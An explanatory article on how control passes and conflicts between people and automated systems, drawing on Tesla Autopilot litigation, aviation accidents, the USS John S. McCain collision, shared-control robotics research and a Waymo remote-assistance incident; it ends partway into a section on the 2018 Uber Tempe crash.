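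Under the regulation, the person is only the first fallback, and the car must have another if the person fails. This goes further than the SAE definition of Level 3, under which the car may stop itself but does not have to. It also matters less whether people can take over, because the system can keep the car under control when the driver does not respond. But stopping is not always safe. The two Ford Mustang Mach-Es in San Antonio and Philadelphia hit cars that were stationary in motorway lanes at night.

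Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 defines a "user-in-charge" as someone who is in the vehicle and in a position to control it while an authorised self-driving feature is engaged. The user-in-charge is generally immune from prosecution for offences arising from how the car drives, such as speeding, but keeps other duties, such as having insurance. A feature can be authorised only if its transition demands allow enough time to take over, the car drives safely in the meantime, and it can deal safely with a user who does not respond. The Act does not specify how many seconds a takeover should allow.

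The government said in June 2025 that it expected to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027, so on that timetable the immunity is not yet available to drivers in October 2026. Once available, the immunity will end if the transition period runs out before the user takes over. The car must still bring itself to a safe state, but the user will again have the legal responsibilities of a driver. This gives people a reason to respond. It also means that someone who has fainted could have responsibilities they cannot meet, although the ordinary criminal law may excuse a driver who suddenly loses consciousness.

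## When human and machine commands both count

A takeover should end with one party in control. In most cars with driver assistance, however, the driver can press a pedal or turn the wheel while the automation is running, and the car may then act on both sets of commands. An override is a human input that displaces some or all of the machine's control, and it does not always switch the machine off. The machine may give up one axis of control, such as speed, and keep steering. It may suspend a single function, such as automatic braking, while the input lasts, or it may add the person's command to its own.

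"Engaged", "overridden" and "disengaged" are therefore three different states. The table shows them for a Tesla with the 2019 version of Autopilot, which combined cruise control with automatic steering.

| State | Who steers | Who sets the speed | What happens once the driver's foot is off the accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engaged | Car | Car | Cruise control keeps working |
| Overridden with the accelerator | Car | Driver | Cruise control resumes at its set speed |
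| Disengaged | Driver | Driver | The car slows down |

The overridden state is easy to mistake for either of the others. A driver who feels the wheel turning by itself may think the car is doing all its usual work, while someone reading the pedal data afterwards may conclude the automation was off. Degani drove in a simpler version of this state for ten miles before his cruise control abruptly took over again.

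### Key Largo, 2019

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S towards a T-junction on Card Sound Road, an unlit rural road in Key Largo, Florida. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, lists the facts both sides agreed on before the trial. Autopilot was on, and its cruise control was limited to 45 mph on that kind of road. McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph. He never pushed the pedal down by more than 20%, so Autopilot stayed engaged and kept steering.

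When a driver overrides the cruise control for six seconds, the dashboard shows a message that the cruise control will not brake. McGee's car displayed this message about 66 seconds before the crash, enough time to travel about 1.8 kilometres at 62 mph. He then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car's sensors detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but the car neither sounded an alert nor braked. It ran the stop sign and hit the Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

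Autopilot aborted 1.65 seconds before the collision, with a visual alert and no stated cause. The car had passed through all three states in little more than a minute. Saying that Autopilot was off at the moment of impact would be true but very misleading, since the car had been steering itself until it was about 46 metres from the Tahoe.

It is less clear what the pedal cancelled. Both sides accepted that pressing it lifted the 45 mph limit and did not affect the steering. They disagreed about whether it also turned off the rest of the automatic speed control and the emergency braking, a separate function that can work at up to 90 mph. The lack of braking does not settle this, because the car might have failed to brake even if McGee had not been pressing the pedal. In a motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) said the emergency braking was designed only for objects in the car's own lane, and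 the Tahoe was parked off the road. One of the plaintiffs' own experts, Alan Moore, never firmly concluded that the emergency braking should have come on.

McGee testified that he knew Autopilot did not make the car self-driving and that detecting stop signs was his job. But he also said he thought that if there was a parked car, his own "would stop and not hit it". At the trial he said, "I trusted the technology too much," as Michigan Public (2025) reported. If he did believe the car would stop, he misunderstood what the active mode would do, which is a form of mode confusion. However, when he testified he had an obvious reason to share the blame.

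There is also strong evidence of complacency. In the three months he had owned the car, McGee had collected 23 "strikeouts", Autopilot's penalty for inattentive driving. He often got Autopilot back by pulling over and shifting into Park, then into Drive. On the last trip he already had one strikeout and was one chime away from another. Mary Cummings, who testified for the plaintiffs, blamed both complacency and confusion about what Autopilot could do, but she conceded that she had no study showing that the name "Autopilot" confused people. She also accepted that McGee might have been looking for his phone even in a car without Autopilot.

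### The Benavides trial

The plaintiffs argued that the car was defective because it let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not meant for, did not use a camera to check that they were paying attention, and did not brake for hazards outside its lane. According to Transport Topics' *Tesla Failed to Stop Autopilot Misuse, Safety Expert Says*, they told the jury that the car should have responded when it detected the end of the road, regardless of how McGee was driving. Tesla replied that nothing on the market in 2019 could have prevented the crash and that no car would have stopped while its driver was telling it to go.

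In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33% (Marquette Law School Faculty Blog, 2025). Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports compensation of $19.5 million for the Benavides side and $23.1 million for Angulo. These sums cover only Tesla's share of the damages, so Angulo's is about a third of the $70 million total the jury set for him. The remaining $200 million of the verdict is punitive damages, so the $243 million total is a poor measure of how the jury divided responsibility for the crash. The plaintiffs had sued McGee separately and settled with him (Fortune, 2025).

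Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. Several business groups supported Tesla in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed on 9 July. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The appeal was still pending in August, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026).

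The appeal depends partly on what an override means. The business groups argue that ordinary buyers who were steering and accelerating, and so overriding the driver assistance, would not expect the car to take control back. This is reasonable for someone who is doing both. But on the facts the court set out, the car "continued to steer" while McGee pressed the pedal. The groups argue as though he had overridden the steering too, when he had overridden only the speed, even if he had a hand on the wheel, as Tesla says.

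Their other argument is stronger. A car that brakes for objects outside its lane will sometimes brake for nothing, and a car behind may hit it. A driver may also press the accelerator for a good reason, such as getting out of a lorry's way. But pressing the accelerator is a command about speed, and only weak evidence that the driver is paying attention. According to Tesla, McGee's foot stayed on the accelerator while he felt around for the phone. If the car could have detected that his eyes were off the road, it would have had some reason to give that command less weight.

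The jury decided that Tesla's design or warnings were legally defective and contributed to the crash. It did not have to establish what McGee believed about the mode, so its verdict cannot resolve the technical questions.

### Katy, 2026

In the June 2026 crash in Katy, Texas, the driver also pressed the accelerator while the car's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software, a Level 2 system, was on. According to the NTSB, the car was going more than 70 mph when it crashed on a street with a 30 mph limit. The news coverage and legal documents contain several conflicting descriptions of the software's state.

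| Account | State of the software |
|---|---|
| NTSB's preliminary report | Engaged, then overridden with the accelerator |
| Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI software | Overridden with the accelerator |
| Bloomberg's paraphrase of Elluswamy | Not engaged |
| A report on the family's lawsuit | Disengaged by the accelerator |
| Headline on Condon's article | A human was steering |
| Criminal complaint | Driver controls the speed, software keeps the steering |

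Elluswamy's post and Bloomberg's paraphrase of it appear a few lines apart in Transport Topics' *NTSB Opens Probe Into Fatal Tesla Crash in Texas* (2026). The word "disengaged" comes from *Tesla Lawsuit Filed Over Death of Martha Avila*. The headline on Condon's article goes further than the NTSB's report, which mentions the pedal but does not say who was steering. The Daily Record's *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash linked to Autopilot* (2026) quotes Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, arguing that the software drives slowly through neighbourhoods and this was a high-speed crash. His argument supports the view that the software did not choose the speed, but it is not evidence about the steering.

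Covering Katy News' *Tesla Driver Charged With Manslaughter After Fatal Crash Into Katy Home* describes the criminal complaint, which gives the fullest account of the steering. Prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter on 1 July. They allege that the software had signalled left and begun to turn towards his next food delivery when he pressed the accelerator. As he pressed harder, the steering wheel straightened. He then held the pedal to the floor for about six seconds, and the car reached about 73 mph.

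The complaint also says that the software keeps steering when the driver presses the accelerator. If so, something else must explain why the car did not complete its turn. The software might have abandoned the turn because the car was going too fast, or the driver might have held the wheel straight. A record of the force on the steering wheel could help show which happened.

The driver told investigators that he last remembered driving on a highway with the software on. He told medical staff that he had put the car in self-driving mode and then "passed out". Hospital tests showed no sign of a seizure, stroke or heart attack, and no alcohol or common street drugs. These results weaken his account but don't rule it out, because tests can come back normal after a brief faint. Investigators found no mechanical fault or stuck pedal. On his phone they found searches such as "Tesla fsd too timid",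 which they take as evidence that he sped up on purpose.

None of this shows mode confusion. If he fainted, he had no belief about the mode. If he pressed the pedal because he was impatient with the software, he may have understood that he was controlling the speed. He might instead have expected the software to finish the turn or stop at the end of the street, which would be mode confusion, but nothing published so far establishes that he did. The NTSB's final report, which should give a probable cause, is due 12 to 24 months after the agency opened its investigation, so no earlier than mid-2027.

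### Force on a control wheel

Pilots had encountered partial overrides long before. On 23 March 1994, the captain of Aeroflot Flight 593, an Airbus A310 flying from Moscow to Hong Kong, let his children sit in his seat while the autopilot was on. His teenage son pressed against the control wheel for about half a minute, which disconnected the autopilot from the ailerons, the wing surfaces that bank the aircraft. The autopilot continued to control the other axes.

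A light came on but no alarm sounded, and the crew did not notice the light. The boy was the first to remark that the aircraft was banking to the right. As the bank steepened, the wings provided less upward lift, and the autopilot tried to hold the altitude by raising the nose. The aircraft eventually stalled and dived. The pilots pulled out of the dive but lost control again, and all 75 people on board died.

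The crew apparently believed that the autopilot was flying the aircraft, but it was only partly in control. Neither the autopilot nor the pilots were controlling the bank angle. The boy had taken control of the ailerons without knowing it, and neither pilot knew that they needed to take over from him. A full autopilot disconnection might have been safer because it is harder to miss.

A month later, a China Airlines Airbus A300 crashed at Nagoya in Japan because of nearly the opposite design. The first officer had accidentally switched the aircraft into go-around mode, which makes it climb away from the runway. The crew pushed the control column forward to continue the landing. In that mode, pushing did not disconnect the autopilot, so it kept moving the horizontal stabiliser to raise the nose while the pilots used the elevator to lower it. For a while the two roughly cancelled out. When the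 crew gave up on the landing and stopped pushing, the nose rose steeply and the aircraft stalled. The crash killed 264 of the 271 people on board.

The crews in both accidents did not know which axes the autopilot still controlled or what it was doing with them. A designer who read about only one of the accidents might conclude that force on the wheel should never disconnect anything, if it was the first, or that it always should, if it was the second.

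### Two sidesticks

Two pilots can also give commands at once. In most Airbus airliners since the A320, each pilot has a small sidestick, and the sticks are not linked, so neither pilot can feel what the other is doing. If both move their sticks, the computer adds the commands and limits the total to what one stick could demand at full deflection. With nose-up as positive and full deflection as 1,

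command = left stick + right stick, limited to the range from −1 to 1.

If one pilot pulls halfway back and the other pushes halfway forward, their inputs cancel out and the aircraft receives no pitch command. If both pull halfway back, their inputs add up to a full nose-up command that neither pilot intended. Lights and a synthetic voice saying "dual input" warn them. Either pilot can hold down a button to cut out the other stick, which works best if they also agree aloud who has control.

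The final report on Air France Flight 447 by the BEA, France's accident investigation bureau, does not support this design as the main explanation for the crash, although popular accounts often blame it. The Airbus A330 fell into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The co-pilot in the right seat pulled the nose up, the aircraft climbed and stalled, and the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

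During the descent, the co-pilot in the left seat gave his own stick priority, and the other co-pilot took priority back almost at once without saying so. The voice recorder captured the "dual input" warning only in the last minute, when the aircraft had already been stalled for more than two minutes. Opposing commands therefore cannot have caused the stall, and the BEA's sequence of causes does not include them.

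The unlinked sticks may still have made recovery less likely. The co-pilot on the left could not feel that his colleague was holding the nose up, and a sidestick is hard to see from the other seat in a dark cockpit. A linked control column would have moved in front of him, though he might have noticed the movement and still not recognised the stall.

Pilots can give conflicting commands even when their controls are linked. In April 2022, both pilots of an Air France Boeing 777 approaching Paris moved their linked control columns at the same time, for a while in opposition to each other. They abandoned the approach and landed safely on the next one.

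### Blending commands in a robot

Robot engineers often mix commands on purpose. A person steering a robot arm or a wheelchair with a joystick may be imprecise, and software that can guess the goal may be able to help. A common rule is

u = (1 − α)u_human + αu_robot,

where u is the command that the motors carry out and α is the robot's share, from 0 to 1. (Lu and colleagues use the same letter for something else, a driver's attention.) At α = 0 the person has full control, and at α = 1 the robot does. When McGee pressed the accelerator, the car in effect set α to 0 for speed and left it at 1 for steering.

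The rule has an awkward property. Suppose that a pillar stands directly in front of a robotic wheelchair. The user steers left, which is −1, and the software steers right, which is +1. With α = 0.5,

u = 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × (+1) = 0,

and the chair drives straight into the pillar. Both plans were safe, and only the average was not.

The chair can hit the pillar even when the two commands are weighted unequally. With these two commands, u = 2α − 1. If clearing the pillar takes a steering command of at least 0.4 in either direction, the chair will hit it whenever α is between 0.3 and 0.7. The danger remains when α changes over time. If the software takes over gradually as it becomes more confident, α passes through the same range on the way from 0 to 1.

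When a pillar blocks the way, the safe commands form two separate groups, and an average of one from each can fall in the unsafe gap between them. The roboticist Peter Trautman showed in 2015 that linear blending is, in general, not the best way to balance safety, efficiency and agreement with the operator. Linear blending follows from his more general method only if the models of the person and the robot each allow a single preferred course, an assumption that fails in front of a pillar.

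### Inferring what the person wants

One possible solution is for the wheelchair to work out that its user wants to go left. The software would then steer left too, and since both commands would be −1, the blend would be −1 for any value of α. Anca Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa developed this idea in *A policy-blending formalism for shared control* (2013). Their robot predicts the person's goal from the movements so far, plans its own way there, and then blends the two commands. They call deciding how much weight to give the robot "arbitration".

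Dragan and Srinivasa tested arbitration by having people guide a robot arm to grasp objects. They varied whether the task was easy or hard, whether the robot had predicted the right object, and whether it helped timidly or aggressively. Aggressive help was useful on hard tasks when the prediction was right, but it got in the way when the prediction was wrong. They concluded that the robot's share of control should depend on its confidence in itself and in the user, and even on who the user is.

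The study only partly supports the reply. Inferring the person's goal removes the conflict when the inference is correct and early enough. Inference is least reliable at the start of a movement, when the person has given little evidence of the goal and an obstacle may already be close. A robot that acts confidently on a wrong inference is worse than one that does nothing. People also respond to the help they get, so an operator who is resisting the robot may move in ways that make its next prediction less accurate.

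In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015) let the robot act without settling on one goal. It assigns a probability to each possible goal and chooses the movement expected to help most across all of them. For instance, it can move towards a shelf while it is still unclear which cup the person wants. In their user study, people finished faster and with less input than with a method that predicts one goal and then blends the person's commands with the robot's. Yet participants' ratings were mixed, because some disliked giving up control even when this saved time.

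Later systems learn how to assist instead of relying on a list of goals. In *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Siddharth Reddy, Dragan and Sergey Levine trained software to estimate how good each possible action is. It discards the actions that look too bad and carries out the remaining one closest to the person's command. At the pillar, driving straight ahead should score badly, so the chair would choose a safe command to the left. The software avoids the averaging problem because it selects a single action instead of averaging commands.

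In the experiments, 12 people tried to land a spacecraft in a video game, and they did better with the software's help than alone. Four others flew a real quadrotor in a pilot study. Both tests were small and used tasks with a clear measure of success. The method also depends on the learned scores. If the software wrongly gives a high score to the gap in front of the pillar, the chair will go there, and the user will appear to have agreed to it.

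In *To the Noise and Back* (2023), Takuma Yoneda and colleagues train a diffusion model, the kind of system that generates images by removing noise, on examples of good behaviour. Their system adds some noise to the person's command and has the model remove it, which moves the command towards those in the examples. Adding more noise corrects the command more and preserves less of the original. The designer must therefore still choose how much authority the person has, but does so by setting the amount of noise instead of α, and an operator is even less likely to know about this setting.

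### Feeling the other controller

Haptic shared control lets the person feel the conflict. The software applies a force to the steering wheel or joystick, and the vehicle follows the position of the control. A driver who disagrees can push harder, or give way if they were wrong about the road. Inagaki and Sheridan's "soft protection" works this way, stiffening the wheel but still letting the driver turn it.

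The forces still add together. If the driver pushes left and the motor pushes right equally hard, the wheel stays in the middle and the car goes straight on, as it does with α = 0.5. The advantage is that the driver knows at once that something is pushing back, a cue the Airbus co-pilots did not get from their sticks.

Sebastiaan Petermeijer, David Abbink and Joost de Winter (2015) tested steering guidance of this kind with 32 people in a driving simulator. Some versions pushed on the wheel all the time, and two pushed only when the car was more than half a metre from the centre of the lane. All of them prevented large errors. Continuous guidance kept the car closer to the centre, and people were more satisfied with the normal-strength continuous version than with the simpler of the two half-metre versions.

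The researchers then switched the guidance off without warning. After continuous guidance, people briefly steered worse, which did not happen with the versions that intervened only outside the band. Drivers' steering forces also varied more with continuous guidance, a sign that they were sometimes fighting it. So drivers can come to rely on constant guidance, and they may not always want it. The experiment tested lane keeping, where the driver and the software mostly have the same goal, so it is weaker evidence about cases where they steer toward different sides of an obstacle.

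Haptic feedback also works only if the person is holding the control. In a hands-free system such as BlueCruise, the driver may not be touching the wheel when a conflict begins, and would then need a sound or a light to notice it.

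## Passing control between people, consoles and remote operators

Many systems give control to only one person or machine at a time so that two cannot issue conflicting commands. Control then has to pass between them, whether they are two pilots, two consoles on a ship's bridge, or a driverless car and an employee in an office. This handoff can fail even when all the equipment works.

### The five steps of a handoff

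Suppose a hospital porter is steering a medicine robot from a desk upstairs and wants a colleague downstairs to take over. A complete handoff has five steps:

1. Offer: she tells him that she wants to give up control.
2. Acceptance: he agrees to take it.
3. Matching: he sets his joystick to the same position as hers.
4. Transfer: the robot starts to obey his joystick and ignore hers.
5. Confirmation: he moves the robot slightly and tells her that it responded.

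If the receiving operator takes control without an offer, the current operator's joystick stops working and she may think the robot has broken down. If she lets go before he accepts, nobody is steering. An incomplete transfer may leave the robot responding to neither joystick or to both, much as an Airbus adds up the commands from two sidesticks. Without confirmation, a failed transfer can go unnoticed until the robot hits something.

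Matching is the easiest step to overlook because it concerns the settings of the controls and not the people. Control engineers call the goal "bumpless transfer", which means that

command just before the transfer = command just after the transfer.

The cargo ship *BBC Africa* had a bump of this kind on 25 August 2023, when her crew moved the steering from the port bridge wing to the centre of the bridge as she was leaving a channel. The rudder swung hard to port against the pilot's orders (Insurance Journal, 2025). The pilot ordered more and more starboard rudder without getting the expected turn. According to The Maritime Executive, the chief officer noticed only then that the indicator light for centre-station control was off. He kept pressing the button that should have transferred control there. The master regained the rudder with an emergency override after about a minute, too late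 to avoid a moored ship. Checking the light and the rudder straight after the transfer might have saved much of that minute.

### USS John S. McCain, 2017

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the American destroyer USS *John S. McCain* turned into the path of the tanker *Alnic MC* in the Singapore Strait. Ten sailors died in the collision. The steering still worked, but control of it had moved to another station, so the NTSB's report, *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* (2019), describes a "perceived loss of steering".

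Sailors could steer the USS John S McCain from five places. Two of them, the helm and the lee helm, were next to each other on the bridge, and a third, aft steering, was a backup station elsewhere in the ship. The number of steps needed to move control depended on the steering mode. At 04:36 the captain had ordered backup manual mode. In this mode, any station could take the steering or the throttles without permission or acknowledgement from the station that had them, according to the Transport Safety Investigation Bureau's *Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018), Singapore's official report.

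The US Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports* describes the transfer differently. It states that an offer of control existed at all the other stations, and that a sailor could take the steering by choosing it from a drop-down menu and accepting. The two descriptions are compatible if only the receiving station had to accept. But if the offer is always open, the helmsman gets no notice that somebody is about to accept it.

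At about 05:19, the captain saw that the helmsman was struggling to steer and manage the throttles at once. He ordered the throttles moved to the lee helm and the steering left where it was. While carrying out the order, a sailor moved the steering as well. According to the NTSB's findings, reproduced in PassageMaker's *NTSB Report McCain Collision*, this transfer was unintentional and was probably made from the lee helm alone.

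| Time | Station with the steering | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 05:20:39 | Lee helm | The rudder moved to the centre |
| 05:21 | Lee helm | The helmsman reported that he had lost steering |
| 05:22:07 | Lee helm | The port propeller shaft began to slow, but the starboard one did not |
| 05:23:01 | Aft steering | Aft steering took control |
| 05:23:16 | Helm | The helmsman took control back |
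| Soon afterwards | Aft steering | Aft steering took control again |
| About 05:23:58 | Aft steering | Collision |

The helmsman had been holding between one and four degrees of right rudder against the current. When control of the steering moved to the lee helmsman's console, the rudder went to the centre and the ship began to drift left. The change was only a few degrees, but it was dangerous in heavy traffic when nobody corrected it. The helmsman thought he could not steer, and the lee helmsman did not know that he had control.

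The crew then looked for a mechanical fault, as the crew of HMNZS *Manawanui* would do seven years later. They switched to other steering units and sent sailors to aft steering. The captain ordered the ship to slow down, but the two throttles were no longer linked, so the lee helmsman slowed only the port shaft. The starboard shaft kept pushing the ship to the left for another 68 seconds, which made the turn worse.

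Aft steering also briefly put the rudder far to the left. The Navy blames a sailor who took control without checking his console, which was set to 33 degrees left. Singapore's investigators describe the same movement as a steering test. The NTSB calls it inadvertent and found that it delayed the turn away from the tanker. On the Navy's account, this was another failure to match settings before taking control, and the mismatch was visible on the console.

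The published findings all attribute the collision to more than the console. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was a lack of effective oversight by the Navy, which led to poor training and inadequate procedures, and it listed backup manual mode among the contributing factors. The written procedures on the bridge did not explain how to transfer control. The lee helmsman was acutely fatigued, and several of the sailors who handled the steering were on loan from a ship with a different system. The console had an emergency override button, and the NTSB found that pressing it when the steering seemed to fail would probably have prevented the collision.

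The touch screens received much of the public attention. In 2019 the Navy decided to give its destroyers physical throttles again after crews overwhelmingly said they preferred them, according to USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019). The NTSB, in a passage quoted by Naval Technology, notes that an operator can see or feel whether mechanical throttles are moving together. This would have helped with the mismatched shafts, but less with the steering, because control of it had already moved when one station took it without needing the other's agreement.

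### Nogales, 2006

On the night of 25 April 2006, a Predator B drone was patrolling the Mexican border for United States Customs and Border Protection. Its pilot controlled it from a ground station in Arizona with two nearly identical consoles, which accidents.app's *Aviation Accident Summaries* calls PPO-1 and PPO-2. The pilot normally used PPO-1, and a border agent operated the camera from PPO-2.

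Each console had a condition lever whose function depended on the console's role. On the console used to fly the aircraft, pushing the lever forward opened the engine's fuel valve, and moving it to the middle closed the valve and stopped the engine. On the console used to operate the camera, the lever controlled the iris, and the middle position was an ordinary setting that locked the iris in place.

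The accident happened in this order:

1. PPO-1 locked up, and the pilot decided to fly from PPO-2.
2. He switched control without moving the levers on PPO-2 to match those on PPO-1, a step the checklist required.
3. The condition lever on PPO-2 was in the middle, so the fuel valve closed and the engine stopped.
4. He saw that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why.
5. He shut down the ground station so that the aircraft would follow its lost-link plan, which was to climb and fly a set route until somebody regained contact.
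6. Without an engine it could not climb, and it glided into the ground about ten miles from Nogales airport. Nobody was hurt.

The transfer worked, and the pilot knew that PPO-2 had control of the aircraft, but PPO-2 immediately sent a command he had not intended. This also fits the definition of a mode error, because the lever now controlled the engine but was in a position suited only to the camera.

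NTSB gave the probable cause as the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of a flight instructor who should have been in the ground station. The pilot had 3,571 flying hours but only 27 on this type of aircraft, according to NTSB's accident brief. The consoles had also locked up repeatedly, and no one had found out why. When PPO-1 had problems before this flight, staff swapped processor cards between the consoles instead of replacing the faulty one, according to Aviation Safety Network. The swap made it more likely that the pilot would need the emergency handoff, and he had to remember its most important step just after his screen froze.

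### When the old controller cannot let go

Requiring both stations to agree before control moves is an obvious remedy for the *McCain* problem, but it would have made things worse at Nogales. PPO-1 had locked up and could not offer or release control.

Designers therefore have to choose between two risks. Requiring the old station's consent can leave control stuck there if that station fails, but without that requirement another station can take control by accident. A sensible compromise is to require consent in normal operation and provide a separate, deliberate action for taking control in an emergency. The *McCain* had roughly this arrangement, but its crew was using the less protected mode for routine sailing. According to Naval Technology, the NTSB recommended that destroyers with this system use computer-assisted steering except in an emergency.

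Software could block a transfer until the levers on the two consoles match, but a pilot with a frozen console may not have time to find out why the new one has not taken over. A better design would transfer control at once and keep the engine at its last setting until the pilot moved the new lever through the matching position. This design would have kept the fuel valve open at Nogales. It does not suit every control, because a rudder held at its old angle for a minute could run a ship aground.

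### "I have control"

Two pilots in a cockpit can hand over control by talking. In the three-step exchange the FAA teaches, the pilot giving up the controls says, "You have the flight controls." The other pilot takes hold of them and answers, "I have the flight controls." The first pilot then repeats the opening phrase and looks to check that the other has the controls. Many pilots use the shorter "You have control" and "I have control".

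The exchange covers the offer, the acceptance and part of the confirmation. It also reveals a failed handover, since a pilot who hears no reply should keep flying. A pilot who needs to take control quickly can begin with "I have control" or an equivalent. On US Airways Flight 1549, which landed on the Hudson River in 2009, the captain said "my aircraft" about 12 seconds after birds hit the engines, and the first officer answered "your aircraft" about a second later.

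A spoken handover between pilots does not make any settings match or pass on what the first pilot has learned. On Lion Air Flight 610, for example, the first officer received control of the aircraft without the information he needed to keep it. Some military and airline crews add a short briefing on speed, altitude and anything unusual, which helps if there is time for it.

Speech alone would not have saved the *McCain* either, because it confirms only what people intend to do. Her sailors meant to transfer control of only the throttles, so a careful exchange would have been about the throttles, and both men would have gone on believing that the helm had the steering. To find out which station controlled the rudder, the helmsman needed to turn his wheel and see whether the rudder moved, while the lee helmsman watched his own screen.

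The evidence that the exchange works is mostly indirect. The FAA promotes it because of accidents, especially in training, in which each pilot thought the other was flying. On Air France Flight 447, one co-pilot took back sidestick priority without saying so. Such cases show how silence can mislead a crew, but not how many accidents the phrases prevent. Since airlines train nearly all their pilots to use them, there is no obvious comparison group. The exchange takes about two seconds and has few drawbacks, so it is worth using even on modest evidence.

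### Driving from a distance and answering from a distance

A remote operator may control a vehicle or only influence it. In remote driving, the operator steers, accelerates and brakes through a data link. In remote assistance, the operator answers a question or approves a plan, and the vehicle drives itself.

| | Remote driving | Remote assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Who steers and brakes | The person | The vehicle |
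| Effect of a slow link | The person reacts late to everything | The vehicle waits longer for an answer |
| Effect of a lost link | The vehicle has no driver until its own fallback begins | The vehicle has no advice and must decide alone |
| Typical human mistake | Steering or braking wrongly | Giving the wrong answer |

Remote driving needs all five steps of a handoff. Matching is hard while the car is moving, because the remote steering wheel must be at the same angle as the car's wheels and the remote driver must already understand the traffic. Stopping the car first makes matching much easier.

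A delay affects everything the remote driver does. She sees the road as it was a moment ago, and her commands reach the car a moment after she gives them. The extra distance the car travels before it responds is

speed × (picture delay + command delay).

At 30 mph, or 13.4 metres a second, a delay of a quarter of a second each way adds 6.7 metres, more than the length of most cars, to the distance a remotely driven car covers during the driver's reaction time. Militaries have dealt with the delay on satellite links by having a crew near the runway handle the takeoff and landing of large drones, while a distant crew controls the rest of the flight. This reduces the problem but adds two handoffs.

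If the link fails completely, the car must first detect the failure. At 30 mph, a car that waits one second for a missing signal and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared travels about 36 metres before it stops. A shorter wait reduces this distance but makes the car brake for briefer interruptions.

An unreliable link also makes full confirmation impossible. A remote driver who sends the message "I have control" cannot know that it arrived until the car replies. That reply can also get lost, so she has to confirm it, and her confirmation needs a reply too. Computer scientists call this the two generals' problem, and proved in the 1970s that no fixed number of messages can make both sides certain of an agreement if any message may get lost.

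Engineers can avoid needing that certainty by giving control an expiry time. The car might accept her commands for half a second at a time, and each new command would renew the period. When the commands stop, control returns to the car without another message. Once the car's acknowledgements stop, she can stop assuming she has control, although she may not know exactly when it changed over. The car then needs a fallback that works in its actual state, unlike the lost-link plan at Nogales, which assumed a running engine.

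Remote assistance is less sensitive to delay because the vehicle can keep monitoring the road and brake while it waits. But the outcome then depends on how the vehicle presents its request and what it does with the answer.

### A school bus in Austin

On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, came upon a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car was travelling in the opposite direction, and Texas law required it to stop. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), it was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, though there was no crash.

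Five other vehicles passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo moved off. Their human drivers broke the same rule, but they were not answering a query sent by a car that had already stopped correctly.

These facts are preliminary, and the NTSB has not yet given a probable cause. The safety researcher Phil Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months. The NTSB describes a remote agent's answer only for the 12 January incident, so it would be wrong to attribute the other reported cases to remote staff. Austin school officials have counted at least 19 cases, according to School Bus Fleet, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing* (2026) covers another on 25 March. In December 2025, a month before the Novi agent's answer, Waymo had notified regulators of a recall to update the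 software of 3,067 vehicles.

The car's question combined two others, so an agent's "No" could mean either that the vehicle did not look like a school bus or that its signals did not seem to be on. The car could not distinguish between these from the answer alone. Nobody has published what the agent could see, or for how long. If the picture showed the bus but not the stop arms, the agent had the authority to answer without enough information to answer well.

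How much weight the car gives an answer matters too. As an invented example, suppose the car's own sensors make it 95% likely that the bus is loading children, and that agents give the wrong answer 2% of the time, independently of the sensors. After a "No", the odds that the bus is loading are

(0.95 × 0.02) : (0.05 × 0.98) = 0.019 : 0.049,

which is a probability of about 28%. Even a "No" from a very reliable agent should not send this car past the bus. If the sensors had left the matter at 50%, the same answer would reduce the probability to 2%. The two possible mistakes also differ greatly in seriousness, because waiting needlessly costs some seconds and driving on wrongly could kill a child. A car could reasonably accept a "Yes" from one agent but require a second opinion or a clear view of retracted stop arms before it acted on a "No".

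Under Waymo's Level 4 classification of its system, the agent was not the driver and did not decide to pass the bus. But the car resumed its journey after the agent answered, and an agent who thinks of the task as labelling pictures may not realise that the car will go if they answer "No". It is fair to hold the agent responsible for a careless answer to a clear picture. But Waymo chose the question, the view it gave the agent and the rule for acting on the reply, so it has far more authority over the result and should have more of the responsibility.

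## The 2018 Uber crash and decisions assigned to nobody

In Austin, a car waited for a person's answer before it moved. On 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car's software predicted a collision and then delayed braking for a second so that its operator could act, but it did not alert her.

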